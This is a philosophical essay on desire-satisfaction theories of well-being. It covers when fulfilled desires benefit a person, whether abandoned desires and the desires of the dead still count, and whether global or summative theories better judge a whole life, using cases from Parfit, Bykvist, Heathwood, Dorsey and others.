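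A defender of the later-time view could base the benefit on how strong the desire used to be, but Forcehimes shows that this doesn't help much. In one example, you start wanting your country to lead the all-time count of Olympic gold medals on Monday, with a desire of strength 12. Your country takes the lead on Tuesday, you lose interest at the end of Wednesday, and your country loses its lead at the end of Friday. On Lin's fully worked-out version of the view, the benefit starts once you have had the desire and what you wanted has come about. It continues as long as you are alive and either the desire or the wanted outcome remains, so here it runs from Tuesday through Friday.

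If you spread the 12 units evenly over these four days, you get 3 a day. But if you die on Wednesday night, the 12 units fall on only two days, at 6 each, because Lin doesn't want people to receive benefits after death. Dying on Wednesday has then doubled the benefit you received on Tuesday, which is absurd. It also conflicts with one of Lin's reasons for the view, that a benefit you receive now can't depend on future events that are still open.

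The alternative is to give you the full 12 units every day, but then length matters far too much. A five-year-old might read a book about space and form a very weak desire, of strength 1, that we are not alone in the universe. If other beings exist throughout her life and she keeps the desire until she dies at seventy-five, she receives more than 25,000 units from it. Worse, she receives just as much if she loses interest the next day and never thinks about it again, because the other beings still exist and either the desire or its object is enough for the benefit to continue. Those who tie the benefit to having the desire avoid this result, since the benefit stops when the child loses interest.

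### Forrester's awareness requirement

Forrester adds to concurrentism the condition that a person benefits at a time only if she is then aware both that the desired thing is so and that she desires it. By awareness he means conscious knowledge, and nobody can know something false. Being aware of both therefore guarantees that the desire and its object exist at the same time.

*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* uses a story to support combining the conditions. An author living under a repressive regime gives his manuscript to a friend, who smuggles it abroad and has it published. In one version, the author has stopped caring by the time the book comes out, and he is indifferent when he hears the news. In another, he still longs for publication but never hears about it and believes it didn't happen. Forrester thinks the author gains nothing in either version. If so, neither having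 the desire at the right time nor being aware of its fulfillment is enough on its own.

In later work, Heathwood requires only belief, so someone benefits if she believes she is getting what she wants, whether or not she is. Forrester objects that this makes self-deception an excellent way to improve one's life, often easier than getting what one wants. It also implies that one could do very well in Nozick's experience machine. He thinks ignoring the person's point of view altogether is the opposite mistake. Someone might have all her desires fulfilled but have misleading evidence that every one of them is frustrated. She would be miserable every day, yet a desire theorist who doesn't require awareness seems to have to say that her life is going perfectly.

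Xiang Yu has a simpler explanation. People who want something usually also want to know whether they have got it, so the deceived woman has plenty of frustrated desires and we need no extra requirement. Forrester replies with two exact duplicates who both want the number of atoms in the universe to be prime. Neither ever finds out. The number is prime in only one duplicate's universe, and Yu's theory implies that he is better off than the other. Forrester also thinks that a dog who wants its owner home gains nothing while she hides in the bathroom, even though it has no concept of knowledge and so can't want to know whether she is home.

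These cases make a good argument against counting it as a benefit when a desire about atoms is fulfilled without the person noticing. They are less convincing about things that matter to the person's own life. Choo mentions people who want not to be spied on, and people whose friends make fun of them behind their backs. Most desire theorists think that spying and mockery harm even people who never find out, and see this as an advantage over hedonism. If Forrester's requirement applies to harms as well as benefits, he has to give up that advantage.

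### Three ways to add up Nagel's case

So far the question has been when a single desire benefits someone. To compare whole periods, we have to combine several attitudes, and the choice between the views now becomes a choice about which cells of the attitude matrix to add. Moreno adds up her numbers for Nagel's case (10 and −5 for the young woman, −3 and 7 for the old one) in three ways:

| Method | Youth | Old age |
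|---|---|---|
| By rows (attitudes held in the period) | 10 − 5 = 5 | −3 + 7 = 4 |
| By columns (attitudes about the period) | 10 − 3 = 7 | −5 + 7 = 2 |
| On the diagonal (held in and about the period) | 10 | 7 |

These sums reflect three accounts, distinguished by Bykvist, of what is good for a person when she favours something and it happens. On the attitude version, her favouring the thing is good for her because the thing happens. The value is located where the attitude is, as on Dorsey's view, so we add along the rows. On the object version, the thing itself is good for her because she favours it. The value is located where the thing is, as on Baber's view, so we add down the columns. On the satisfaction version, the combination of her favouring the thing and its happening is good for her, though neither is good for her on its own. Only combinations that fall wholly within a period count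 towards how well she does in it, so we read the diagonal, as concurrentists would.

Choo's theory gives yet another result. If we extend his rule from benefits to harms, the young woman's −5 is not counted, because the preference behind it is about the future and she no longer holds that preference in old age. The old woman's −3 is subtracted from her old age, when she has the regret. Youth then scores 10 and old age scores 7 − 3 = 4.

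All four methods rank youth above old age in this version of Nagel's case, but they differ in how much better they rate it. To choose between them, we need cases in which their rankings differ.

### Bykvist's case for the diagonal

Bykvist calls his rule diagonalism. A period is good for a person if and only if she favours it during that period, and the more strongly she favours it then, the better it is for her. Her earlier and later attitudes towards it make no difference.

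Diagonalism gives the same answer to Nagel's question no matter who asks it or at what age. It also fits a synchronic reading of the resonance constraint, on which a period is good for someone only if she cares about it while living through it. A small child may be unable to imagine adult life, and as an adult she may have forgotten her early childhood, which leaves the off-diagonal cells of the table empty. Diagonalists can still compare the two periods, because they only need to know how much she liked each at the time.

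His most important argument uses two lives that seem to improve. In the first, a woman dislikes her early life but looks forward to her later life. Later she loves her life and hates to think of her past:

| | About early life | About later life | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Held early** | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Held later** | −4 | 4 | 0 |

In the second, she dislikes her early life and dreads what is coming, but later she is happy with both:

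| | About early life | About later life |
|---|---|---|
| **Held early** | −2 | −4 |
| **Held later** | 2 | 4 |
| **Column sum** | 0 | 0 |

In both lives she dislikes the early period while living through it and likes the later period while living through it, so her life seems clearly to get better. The values on the diagonal also rise, from −2 to 4. But the row sums in the first life and the column sums in the second show no improvement. The argument assumes that liking something to degree 2 exactly cancels disliking something to degree 2. Bykvist says that the degrees needn't match, as long as some amount of liking cancels some amount of disliking.

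But diagonalism can conflict with a person's preferences. In the second life, suppose the later self rates early life 4 and later life 2. Both selves then prefer the early period, since the early self rates it −2 and later life −4. Diagonalism still implies that the later period was better for her, because she disliked the early one while living through it. Bykvist accepts this implication. It would be odd to tell someone that her best years were the ones she hated at the time, just because she hated the thought of the others even more and now feels nostalgic.

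He also shows that the principle behind the objection leads to trouble. It is the principle that one period is better than another whenever the person prefers it in both periods. With three periods, this can go round in a circle:

| | About first | About second | About third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Held in first** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Held in second** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Held in third** | 1 | 3 | 2 |

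The first and second selves both prefer the first period to the second, the second and third selves both prefer the second to the third, and the third and first selves both prefer the third to the first. So each period would be better than one of the others and worse than the other, and none would be best. On the diagonal, where each self scores its own period, all three periods score 2.

### Moreno's reply

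Moreno thinks Bykvist treats two questions as one. The first is how well off a woman is during a period, and the second is how good that period is for her. Suppose someone gives her a watch and a ring when she is young, and she keeps both for life. We can put her attitudes in a table with a row for each age and a column for each object. To find how well the two objects together suit her at twenty-five, we add along the row for that age. We add down the ring's column to find how good the ring is for her over her whole life. Both questions are sensible, and neither answer refutes the other. This is harder to see with periods because the rows and the columns both stand for periods.

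Moreno can therefore say that each of the two improving lives improves in one sense. In the first, the woman is equally well off throughout, but the columns add up to −6 and 6, so the later period is much better for her. In the second, the two periods are equally good for her, but the rows add up to −6 and 6, so she is much better off in the later one. Moreno attributes any remaining intuition that either life improves in both senses to the confusion described earlier between disliking another period and imagining how one would dislike it now. If the young woman really minds what happens to her at seventy-five, Moreno sees no good reason to leave that out of how well off she is at twenty-five.

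She also gives each question a practical use. If we are deciding whether to add a period to someone's life, we should look at the column, which shows how all of the person's selves feel about that period. If we want to comfort a friend when she is worst off, we should look at the row, which shows how well her attitudes at each time are fulfilled.

The row sum is the weak point. Moreno imagines the young woman in the first life saying that hope for a better future made her life worth living. This is plausible, but she feels that hope at the time, so it could make her youth better on any theory that counts how youth felt. To test the row sum, we need to remove the hope. Suppose she wants a good later life and will have one, but is convinced she won't. The row sum still includes 2 extra points for her youth, enough to cancel all her misery. Few people would say this makes her youth less bad,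 except perhaps those who already accept Dorsey's backdated benefits.

The column is easier to defend, because it is natural to count all of someone's attitudes when asking how good a thing is for her overall. But that question seems to be about what the period contributes to her whole life, and Bykvist agrees that attitudes from other times matter to that.

### Off-diagonal attitudes and the whole life

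Bykvist is a diagonalist only about temporal well-being. He thinks we shouldn't add up the diagonal to work out how good a whole life is, because people want things to happen in a certain order as well as at particular times. For example, someone may want to work hard before being thanked for it. Nearly all projects and plans involve preferences like this, and a list of how much someone liked each moment leaves them out.

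Bykvist gives three examples. A child grows up in adversity and longs for a fulfilling life, which she eventually gets. A writer finishes his life's work and falls into a coma just before it is sent off and published. An artist can't value her achievements while she is depressed, but appreciates them when she is old. In Bykvist's view, the child's later fulfilment doesn't make her childhood any less bad, and the artist's later appreciation doesn't improve the years of depression. But he thinks each person's life as a whole is better because an attitude from one time matched what happened at another.

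On the satisfaction version, a fulfilled desire can add to the value of a life without adding to the value of a particular period. The good thing is the combination of an attitude and its object, which can be decades apart, so the combination need not belong to either time. Bykvist leaves open whether it belongs to no time, as Bradley thinks, or to the two times together, as Purves does. On the attitude and object versions, the good thing is the attitude or its object. Both have dates, so neither can add to the value of the life without also adding to the value of a period.

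Moreno objects that this leaves a complicated relation between periods and lives. Her own two ways of adding always give the same total, which is 9 in Nagel's case (5 + 4 or 7 + 2). Bykvist's total depends on how much weight he gives to attitudes about other times, which are in the off-diagonal cells. The diagonal cells add up to 17 and the off-diagonal cells to −8, so the woman's life scores 17 if the off-diagonal cells get no weight, 13 at half weight and 9 at full weight. Bykvist doesn't choose a weight, but he suggests that it may depend on how long the woman held the attitude, how she came to have it, how closely connected she is psychologically to the self it concerns, and how worthwhile its object is.

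## Whether abandoned desires still count

People often lose a desire before it is fulfilled. Dorsey quotes Richard Brandt, who imagined that his six-year-old son had decided to celebrate his own fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. Brandt thought that we hardly need to consider this wish when planning for the boy's lifetime well-being. He added that we pay no attention to our own past desires, and concluded that the aim of maximising the satisfaction of a person's desires over a lifetime is unintelligible.

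In another familiar case, a sceptic has always wanted to die without a priest in the room, but in her last days she asks for one. Parfit adds that between the ages of seven and twenty-four, he himself most wanted to be a poet. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later wanted something else. He then lost the desire, though he never decided that poetry was less worthwhile. Does his old desire give him a reason to write poems now?

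When someone has abandoned a desire, we can ask whether fulfilling it would make her life go better, whether she now has a reason to fulfil it, and whether anyone else does. The answers can differ. A friend who promised a sceptic to keep priests away may have some reason to do so after she changes her mind, even if it does her no good. If the poems a man wrote at fifty somehow benefited his younger self, who longed to write them, he might still have no reason to care about that benefit.

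### The argument from symmetry

Parfit uses the poet case against a theory of rationality on which each of us has most reason to do whatever best fulfils our own desires over our whole lives. The theory explains why a young woman should save for old age even if she doesn't care about it yet. She will care later, and defenders of the theory say that it makes no difference when someone has a desire. But then they seem to be stuck with the following argument:

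1. A person has a reason now to fulfil desires that she will have later, even if she doesn't have them yet.
2. It makes no difference in itself when she has a desire.
3. So she also has a reason now to fulfil desires that she used to have, even if she has lost them.

Suppose a man spends fifty years trying to save Venice, then loses interest in the city with only a few years left to live. If abandoned desires still count, and a strong desire counts for more the longer it lasts, his fifty years of wanting to save Venice may outweigh everything he wants in the years he has left. It would then be irrational for him to stop paying into the city's preservation fund, although he doesn't care about it and never will again.

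Parfit doesn't think he should start writing poems. He argues that the theory's defenders must either accept that he has a strong reason to write them, which most of us would find hard to believe, or give up the claim that timing is irrelevant. If they give it up, they need another explanation of why desires we don't have yet should count when desires we no longer have do not.

### Ways of blocking the argument

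Perhaps the person wanted the thing only if he would still want it later. Dorsey thinks this explains much of the force of Brandt's example, since a six-year-old who wants a roller-coaster ride at fifty almost certainly wants it only if he still likes the idea then. But it doesn't apply to the poet, who wanted to be one whether or not the desire lasted. Rønnow-Rasmussen concludes that appealing to conditional desires reduces the number of troublesome past desires but doesn't solve the problem for the rest.

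He also questions whether conditional desires are as common as they look. A person who seems to have lost a desire may still have it, along with a stronger new one. The sceptic, for example, may still want to die without a priest but want comfort more. If so, she hasn't abandoned her old desire, and we only have to weigh two desires that she has now.

If she has come to believe in God, her old desire rested on a judgement that she now rejects, and it seems reasonable to ignore a desire once we think it was a mistake. Parfit agrees, except in the minority of cases where we regard our own change of mind as a corruption. He remarks that many poets make worse and worse selections in successive editions of their *Selected Poems*. A poet who knew this about himself should give more weight to his earlier choices. But Parfit says that such a poet still believes what he used to believe, even if he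 cares about it less.

This reply doesn't cover the poet case either, because Parfit lost that desire without changing his values. It is also awkward for anyone who wants future desires to count equally. If people may ignore values they have rejected, it is hard to see why they must respect values they reject now but will later adopt. This applies even to someone who expects to grow wiser, because if he can predict a particular change of mind and thinks it will be an improvement, he has in effect changed his mind already.

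One might instead discount the wish for the roller coaster because, although the man of fifty is the same person as the boy who had it, he would get no satisfaction from its fulfilment. Rønnow-Rasmussen considers a theory based on this idea, which gives value only to the pleasure that accompanies the experience of getting what one wants. It excludes all lost desires, but also too much else. He wants his daughters to be happy whether or not he ever finds out, and on this theory the fulfilment of that desire would add nothing of value unless it pleased him. It is also unclear why a theory that values pleasure should value only the pleasure of fulfilled desires.

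The remaining reply is that only present desires count. This is ambiguous, as two examples in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (Heathwood 2006) show. In one, a man has wanted all his life to have rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party, but a week beforehand his tastes change and he wants easy listening. It would be absurd to force the rock and roll on him. In the other, a man wants to play pushpin, a simple game, but after one more day he will want poetry instead for the rest of his life. If we had to give him one or the other permanently, poetry would do him more good. So we can't just go by what someone wants at the moment of decision.

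Concurrentists get both examples right, because the first man will want easy listening at the party and the second will want poetry for years to come. They can also answer Parfit's challenge without relying on a bias against the past, because they count a desire only if it exists at the same time as its object. The young saver will still want comfort when she is old and comfortable, but the middle-aged Parfit will no longer want to be a poet when he writes his poems. If he were to wish at seventy that he had written poems at fifty, that wouldn't count either.

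This seems to be the best way to block the argument, at least about well-being. It won't satisfy people who think we can benefit from what happens before or after we want it, since they need another explanation of why the poet gains nothing.

### Could fulfilling a lost desire improve the past?

They could also say that he does gain, but before he is fifty. Bruckner (2013), in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, argues that when something fulfils a desire a person no longer has, it raises her well-being in the past. Many desires, he points out, take time to fulfil, and the person benefits during that time. Suppose a woman wants to sail across an ocean. It is more natural to say that the whole voyage is good for her than that she benefits only at the instant she reaches port. But then whether she is getting what she wants on the third day depends partly on whether she completes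 the crossing. Bruckner thinks that once we allow a benefit to come this long before the events that secure it, we have to allow longer gaps too, including cases in which the desire has gone by the time the event occurs.

The sailor's case doesn't obviously commit us to the same conclusion about the poet. The sailor still wants to cross the ocean throughout the voyage, and on every day of it she is doing part of what she wants. A concurrentist can accept that benefits take time and still insist that the desire must last as long as they do. Extending the conclusion to the poet needs an argument for dropping that requirement, and the fact that fulfilment takes time doesn't provide one.

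Bruckner denies that his view involves backward causation and thinks some of the resistance to it comes from hedonism. If we judge the earlier years by how they felt, nothing that happens now can improve them. But most desire theorists already hold that events can benefit people without affecting how anything feels.

Ben Bradley objects with the example of Kate, a pianist who practises hard throughout September and gives a spectacular concert at the end of the month. We would naturally say that she sacrificed her well-being in early September for the sake of the concert. But if the concert made those weeks better for her, it is hard to see what she sacrificed. Dorsey, who thinks that benefits belong to the time of the desire, replies that Kate gave up evenings with friends and other things she wanted, which is a sacrifice in one respect. Whether the weeks were worse for her overall depends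 on whether she wanted those things more than she wanted to play well.

Dorsey also discusses a harder case. At thirty, a man wants never to get Alzheimer's disease. In one possible life he gets it at fifty and in another at seventy-nine, and the desire ends when the disease begins. Either way he dies at eighty. The second life contains twenty-nine more years of a desire that the disease will frustrate, so it seems worse, although we would all choose it. Dorsey replies that the man would normally want any period of illness to be short, and would want to be rid of the disease once he had it. If neither is true, Dorsey finds it not so implausible that the second life is worse in this respect. This is consistent, but it illustrates what people have to accept if they want to date benefits in this way.

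In a 2013 talk published as a University of Oxford podcast, Kazunobu Narita argues against Baber's view that fulfilling a desire someone has lost benefits them when the desired event happens. The resonance constraint supports Narita, since a roller-coaster ride that a man doesn't care about at fifty doesn't seem to be good for him then. But it doesn't count against Bruckner's view, because the man was very keen on the ride when he was six.

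### From past benefits to present reasons

Even if Bruckner is right that we can benefit our past selves, we can still ask whether we should. Dorsey imagines having a strong desire to play the organ at a later time, but very slightly preferring not to when that time comes. If playing fulfils the old desire, it benefits him in the past more than it harms him now, so he seems to have most reason to play. That is hard to believe, and a critic might conclude that later events can't affect earlier well-being.

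Dorsey thinks this is incomplete, because the critic also needs the principle that prudence requires us to maximise well-being over our whole lives, including the past. To see why someone might reject that principle, suppose that hedonism is true and time travel is possible. You have a book of knock-knock jokes. You can read it tomorrow and laugh a little, or send it back to your twelve-year-old self, who will laugh a lot. If you think it rational to care more about your future than your past, you will keep the book. You can accept that your younger self would have enjoyed it and still say that prudence concerns only present and future benefits. You can say the same about the organ.

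So a lost desire could affect how well someone's life has gone without giving her any reason to act. Dorsey argues that people who are biased towards the future can't use that bias to show that past benefits are impossible. He neither accepts nor rejects the bias itself.

The roller coaster is different because the son still has his desire when his father is making plans. Dorsey distinguishes what the father should do given his evidence from what he has reason to do given all the facts. On the evidence, the boy's wish will probably fade and in middle age he will prefer to stay at home with a detective novel, so booking the ride would be foolish. But if the father knew that the wish was strong and unconditional, and that his son would be merely indifferent at fifty, Dorsey thinks he would have a reason to arrange the ride. He compares the boy's wish to wanting to still be teaching philosophy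 in forty years, whatever one wants by then.

Combining this with a bias towards the future has an odd result. While the boy is six, his father has a reason to arrange the ride, because it benefits the boy now. On the fiftieth birthday the same benefit lies forty-four years in the past, so neither of them has any reason to go through with the ride, and the father should apparently have made the booking impossible for his son to cancel.

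Some philosophers avoid this by limiting the bias towards the future. They think we can reasonably care less about past pleasures and pains, but that the success of a long-term project matters equally whenever we pursued it. This view is somewhat plausible, since Parfit notes that the bias doesn't apply to events that give us pride or shame, and most people would care if they learned that their best work had failed, even if they had finished it years ago.

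A related argument appeals to fairness between a person's selves. If I expect my later self to carry on with my projects, I can hardly refuse to do the same for my earlier self. This argument applies only to people who have that expectation. A philosopher who would be content for his older self to give up philosophy for gardening can abandon his younger self's poetry without inconsistency.

### Unfinished projects and sunk costs

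Carrying on for the sake of the past may look like the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of treating what you have already spent and can't recover as a reason in itself to continue. If a film bores you, the price of the ticket is no reason to stay, because you have lost the money either way.

Past desires differ from past investments, since a person can have either without the other. Parfit might have longed to be a poet for seventeen years without writing a line. If that desire gives him a reason to write now, it does so even though he has invested nothing. Someone else may have put years into a business that she never cared about and started only to please her parents. She has no past desire to honour, and if she carries on only because of those years, she commits the sunk cost fallacy.

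In the Venice case, the same man had the desire and bore the costs. His payments are gone whatever he does, so they are no reason to make another. But whether his life's work succeeded may still depend on what he does now. If the fund would collapse without him, stopping would mean that he had worked for fifty years in vain, and continuing could make those years part of a success. Someone who continues for this reason is trying to affect what his efforts amounted to, not to recover what he spent.

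This reasoning applies only when the past is open in this way. If other donors will save Venice anyway, he is already one of the city's saviours, and his next payment does nothing for the success of his earlier work. The reasoning is also easy to abuse, since anyone with a failing project can claim that finishing it would redeem the effort. Finishing a bad novel does make it true that the author finished it, but that may be worth much less than the year it would take. Nor does the reasoning support the roller-coaster wish, because nobody's efforts depend on whether the man takes the ride.

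### What other people should do

Rønnow-Rasmussen raises this question for preference utilitarians, who want to fulfil everyone's preferences as far as possible. In his example, Tom has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed selling their childhood home, but she recently changed her mind and is now mildly in favour. If past preferences count in proportion to their strength, Tom should keep the house to satisfy a preference his sister no longer has, even if this frustrates her.

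The same view looks worse in a stranger case, where we have to choose which of two worlds will continue to exist. In the first, living beings get the experiences they want. In the second, everyone has died, but the things they wanted exist. The view implies that we should keep the second world if the dead wanted those things strongly enough.

Utilitarians could give past preferences less weight, but they would need to justify doing so. Suppose they count a past preference only when it doesn't compete with a present one. Rønnow-Rasmussen objects that if fulfilling a preference has intrinsic value, that value can't depend on whether another preference competes with it. This objection relies on G. E. Moore's view that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic nature, which Dorsey doubts. Even without Moore's view, adding the restriction just to get the right answer about Tom would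 be ad hoc.

Tom may have other reasons to consider what his sister used to want. Heathwood thinks that fulfilling a desire someone no longer has does them no good in itself, but he points out that past desires are often decent evidence of what a person wants now or will want later. If Tom's sister opposed the sale for twenty years and came to accept it last week, he might sensibly wait a month. He would be waiting for the sake of his sister as she is now and will be, not for the preference she has lost.

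Grandjean and Baehni, in *Moral Duties to Past-Selves*, make the stronger claim that we have duties to our past selves. Many people believe that we have duties to ourselves and to people who are no longer present, and Grandjean and Baehni think it would then be arbitrary to leave our past selves out. But past selves differ from absent people in an important way, because there still seems to be someone who can release us from a promise made to them. If Tom promised his sister never to sell the house, she can release him because she is still there to be asked. If she made the promise to herself, it seems that she can release herself just as easily.

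### Desires of the dead

The dead can't release anyone or change their minds, so their desires are a limiting case in which the desire has gone but no later self disagrees with it. Parfit thinks that a desire theorist who counts only desires about a person's own life should distinguish between two people who want Venice to survive. If a flood destroys the city after both have died, this is no misfortune for the one who merely wanted it to last. But if the other spent fifty years trying to save the city, his life's work was in vain, and so his life went less well than we had thought.

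Parfit thinks it is defensible either to accept or to deny this conclusion, though he suspects that those who deny it are relying on hedonism. In a passage that Dorsey quotes, Parfit considers an exile who wants to have been a successful parent and never learns that his efforts failed. If the failure is bad for the exile despite his ignorance, it is hard to see why it would stop being bad for him if he were dead, since death only ensures that he never finds out.

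Heathwood, whose theory requires a person to believe that she is getting what she wants, denies that fulfilling the wishes of the dead adds to their well-being. There could still be other reasons to fulfill those wishes. A commenter on *What we owe the past*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that societies probably run more smoothly when people can expect others to make some effort to respect their wishes after they die.

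Counting the desires of the dead doesn't commit us to counting those that living people have abandoned. The living have other desires now, and fulfilling an old one can frustrate those. If the sceptic had died a week earlier, before she asked for the priest, her friends could have kept him out of the room without going against anything she wanted, but now they would be frustrating her desire to see him. These current desires explain the difference better than the fact that the dead never changed their minds, since Parfit didn't change his either when he lost interest in writing poetry.

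## Preferences about a whole life and momentary desires

Even if we know which desires count and when they benefit someone, we still need a way to use them to judge the life as a whole. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, distinguishes two ways of doing this. Summative theories give each fulfilled desire a positive number and each unfulfilled one a negative number, with larger numbers for more intense desires, and add them up. Global theories count only global preferences, which are about a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. They leave out local preferences, which concern a particular moment or thing.

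The two kinds of theory can disagree because, as Heathwood notes in his survey, a person may prefer a life that contains less desire fulfilment. Parfit thinks the global theories are more plausible in such cases.

### The addictive drug

Parfit imagines telling someone who accepts a summative theory that he is about to make her life go better by injecting her with an addictive drug. From then on, she will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if she doesn't fulfil it within an hour. She will always have plenty of the drug, the injections feel neither good nor bad, and the rest of her life goes on as before. She would rather not become an addict, and she will always mildly regret it if she does, because she dislikes the thought of being addicted to anything and has to remember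 to carry her supplies.

We can use invented numbers to illustrate what the summative theory implies. Suppose she has forty years left, or 14,600 mornings, and each craving has a strength of 10. Her wish not to be addicted has a strength of 2, but we can give it more weight by counting it every day instead of once.

| | Not addicted | Addicted |
|---|---|---|
| **Morning cravings** | 0 | 146,000 |
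| **Wish not to be addicted** | 29,200 | −29,200 |
| **Summative total** | 29,200 | 116,800 |
| **Global total** | 29,200 | −29,200 |

If we count only these desires, the summative theory implies that the drug makes her life four times as good. This would change only if her wish were more than half as strong as the craving. The global theory counts only the wish, so it implies that she is better off without the drug. Parfit says the theory can leave out the cravings because she already took them into account when she formed her preference about being an addict.

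Parfit argues against trying to save the summative theory by ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. Someone in agony has an intense desire to be out of that state, and would much prefer not to have that desire, since without it she wouldn't be in pain. The revised theory would ignore her desire, and so imply that agony isn't bad for her.

Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, doubts that Parfit's drug case makes sense. The addict badly wants the injection, knows when she is getting it, and still wants it while she gets it, yet we are supposed to imagine that she feels no pleasure. On Parfit's own account, an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it. And if the injections are pleasant, the drug is hard to distinguish from morning coffee, or from a harmless food that a friend teaches you to love. Heathwood adds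 that the word "addiction" makes us assume something bad is happening, although Parfit stipulated that nothing bad is happening.

This is a good objection to Parfit's version of the case, but we can change the case. Suppose the drug makes her want, every morning, what Forrester's duplicates wanted, which is for the number of atoms in the universe to be prime. The number is prime, but she never finds out. This version involves no pleasure, and it still seems absurd that thousands of these fulfilments would improve her life. Heathwood can dismiss it because of his belief requirement, but summative theorists without such a requirement can't.

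### Fifty superb years

Parfit's other case against adding up fulfilled desires is a choice between fifty years of extremely high quality and an endless life that is always barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If we add them up, the second life eventually has the higher total. Parfit doesn't believe it would be better, and he thinks he would globally prefer the fifty years whichever life he led.

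Heathwood points out that this last detail undermines the argument. Summative theories count all desires, including global ones. If Parfit spent the endless life wishing he had the other one, that wish would be frustrated every day, and the frustration could easily outweigh the small pleasures.

We can remove the wish by supposing that the person in the long life takes each day as it comes. But Heathwood argues that the long life really is better. Most people would prefer a hundred years that are each 95 percent as good to the original fifty. They would also prefer two hundred years at 95 percent of that quality, and so on. After sixty such steps, each year is worth less than 5 percent of what it was at the start, but the life lasts more than fifty billion billion years. If every step is an improvement, the last life is better than the first.

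Global preferences don't solve this problem for Parfit. If he prefers each life to the one before it and still prefers the first to the last, his preferences are circular, and a theory that ranks the lives by them implies that the first life is both better and worse than the last.

### What makes a preference global

Parfit's definition of a global preference is not very clear, and Heathwood shows that it can exclude major desires and include momentary cravings. Parfit once hoped to become a philosopher, and few desires are bigger than that, but it isn't about his whole life. An addict's injection this morning is part of her life, and she can consider that part as a whole. If that makes her craving for it global, the global theory has to count it.

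Parfit's remark that the addict has already considered her cravings suggests a better test of whether a preference is global. A preference is global to the extent that it compares ways a stretch of life could go, including the smaller desires the person would have and fulfil along the way. The addict's wish not to be addicted counts as global because it is about years of cravings and injections, whereas her craving is only about the next injection. It seems right that being global is a matter of degree.

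Global preferences need not be strong. In the table, the craving is five times as strong as the wish, but it is still a local preference. *Global Preferences* (2005), a post on a philosophy blog, argues that the strength of a desire is a poor guide to its importance. A torturer does you no good by giving you an overwhelming desire for him to stop and then fulfilling it.

Second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, are easy to confuse with global ones. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* lists favouring higher-order desires and favouring global desires as separate ways of improving the desire theory. The wish not to be addicted is both second-order and global. But a desire can be global without being about one's desires, such as wanting a life in the country, or second-order without being global, such as a dieter's wish to stop craving the cake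 in front of her, which concerns only the next five minutes.

How long someone has had a preference doesn't determine whether it is about their life as a whole. A man may want his tea strong every day for sixty years without having any view about his life, and a woman may decide in one afternoon that she wants to spend her life as a nun.

### When global preferences change

In the drug case, the person prefers not to be an addict both before and after the injection. Parfit says there are countless cases like this, in which someone would have the same global preference whichever way his life went. These cases suit his theory best. Suppose instead that the woman in Nagel's example wants at twenty-five for her whole life to be adventurous, and at seventy-five wishes it had all been quiet. Both preferences are fully global, so we can't decide which to follow by favoring global preferences over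 local ones.

A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well Being* makes it hard to accept that a person's current preference should decide what is good for her. A boy is so angry at his mother for forbidding him to go to a nightclub that he holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger. *Well Being* uses the case against theories that count only current desires of any kind, but it also works against counting only current global preferences, since we can suppose that for the moment he wants his life to end at fifteen. Relying on current preferences also gives one answer for the woman in Nagel's case at twenty-five and another at seventy-five, which is the relativism that Bykvist treats as a last resort.

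Letting a person's last preference decide would at least give one answer, and it would come from someone looking back on everything. *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, a working paper published by the Happier Lives Institute, describes a reformed hedonist who partied hard as a student. He was happy, got what he wanted and was very satisfied with his life. In old age he turns puritanical and concludes that those years went badly for him. The paper presents his ability to revise the verdict as part of the charm of such theories, but I see it as a reason to doubt them. If he had died at sixty, before his change of heart, he would still have approved of his student days. I find it hard to believe that how well he was doing at twenty depends on whether he lived long enough to change his mind.

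Counting the preference a person held longest avoids giving so much weight to a late change of mind, but it gives too much weight to early preferences. A woman might want a convent life from the age of ten until she loses her faith at forty-five, then want a life outside until she dies at seventy-five. She held the first preference for thirty-five years and the second for thirty, so the rule implies that she would have been better off staying in the convent for her last thirty years, when she didn't want to be there. In smaller matters, the rule also implies that the man in Heathwood's birthday party example should get rock and roll, because he wanted it all his life and went off it only a week before.

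The most attractive candidate for what sets a person's good is the preference she would form if she knew as much as possible about the lives she could lead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who began training as a monk very young. He can stay in the monastery or work outside as a cook or a gardener, and he chooses to stay because he has no idea what the other lives are like. His preference is global, meaning that it concerns his whole life, but we have little reason to trust it. If he would choose to be a gardener after learning about all three lives, that preference seems a better guide to what is good for him.

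But what an informed person wants may be useless to an uninformed one. Heathwood quotes James Griffin, who says he might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but giving it to him now wouldn't benefit him. Similarly, a man who would love a life of scholarship if he knew what it was like from the inside may get nothing out of it as he is. The usual solution is to ask what his informed self would want for his uninformed self. Heathwood objects that the informed self might find the uninformed self's ignorance pathetic and wish him ill. We could stipulate that the informed self wants what is good for him, but then our account of what is good for him would be circular.

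Appealing to the better-informed self doesn't settle Nagel's case either, because Bykvist stipulates that both selves are equally well informed. One could instead give some weight to each self's preference, but this requires a way of weighing the selves against each other.

### Are life-satisfaction theories the same view?

Social scientists often measure well-being by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. Life-satisfaction theories hold that well-being consists in this kind of overall judgement. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* argues that these theories are the same as the global desire theory, although philosophers have usually treated them as rivals to desire theories. Both let the person decide what makes her life go well. According to the paper, she can judge how her life is going overall only by comparing it with how she wants it to go.

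The paper considers two ways of telling the views apart. Daniel Haybron says that life satisfaction is a state of mind, whereas a desire can be fulfilled without the person's knowing. The paper replies that each theory has a version that depends only on the person's state of mind and a version that doesn't. Heathwood's desire theory requires only that the person believe the desire is fulfilled, while on L. W. Sumner's life-satisfaction theory, satisfaction based on false information doesn't count. The second possible distinction is that satisfaction is a judgement and desire is not, but working out what one wants from a whole life also takes judgement.

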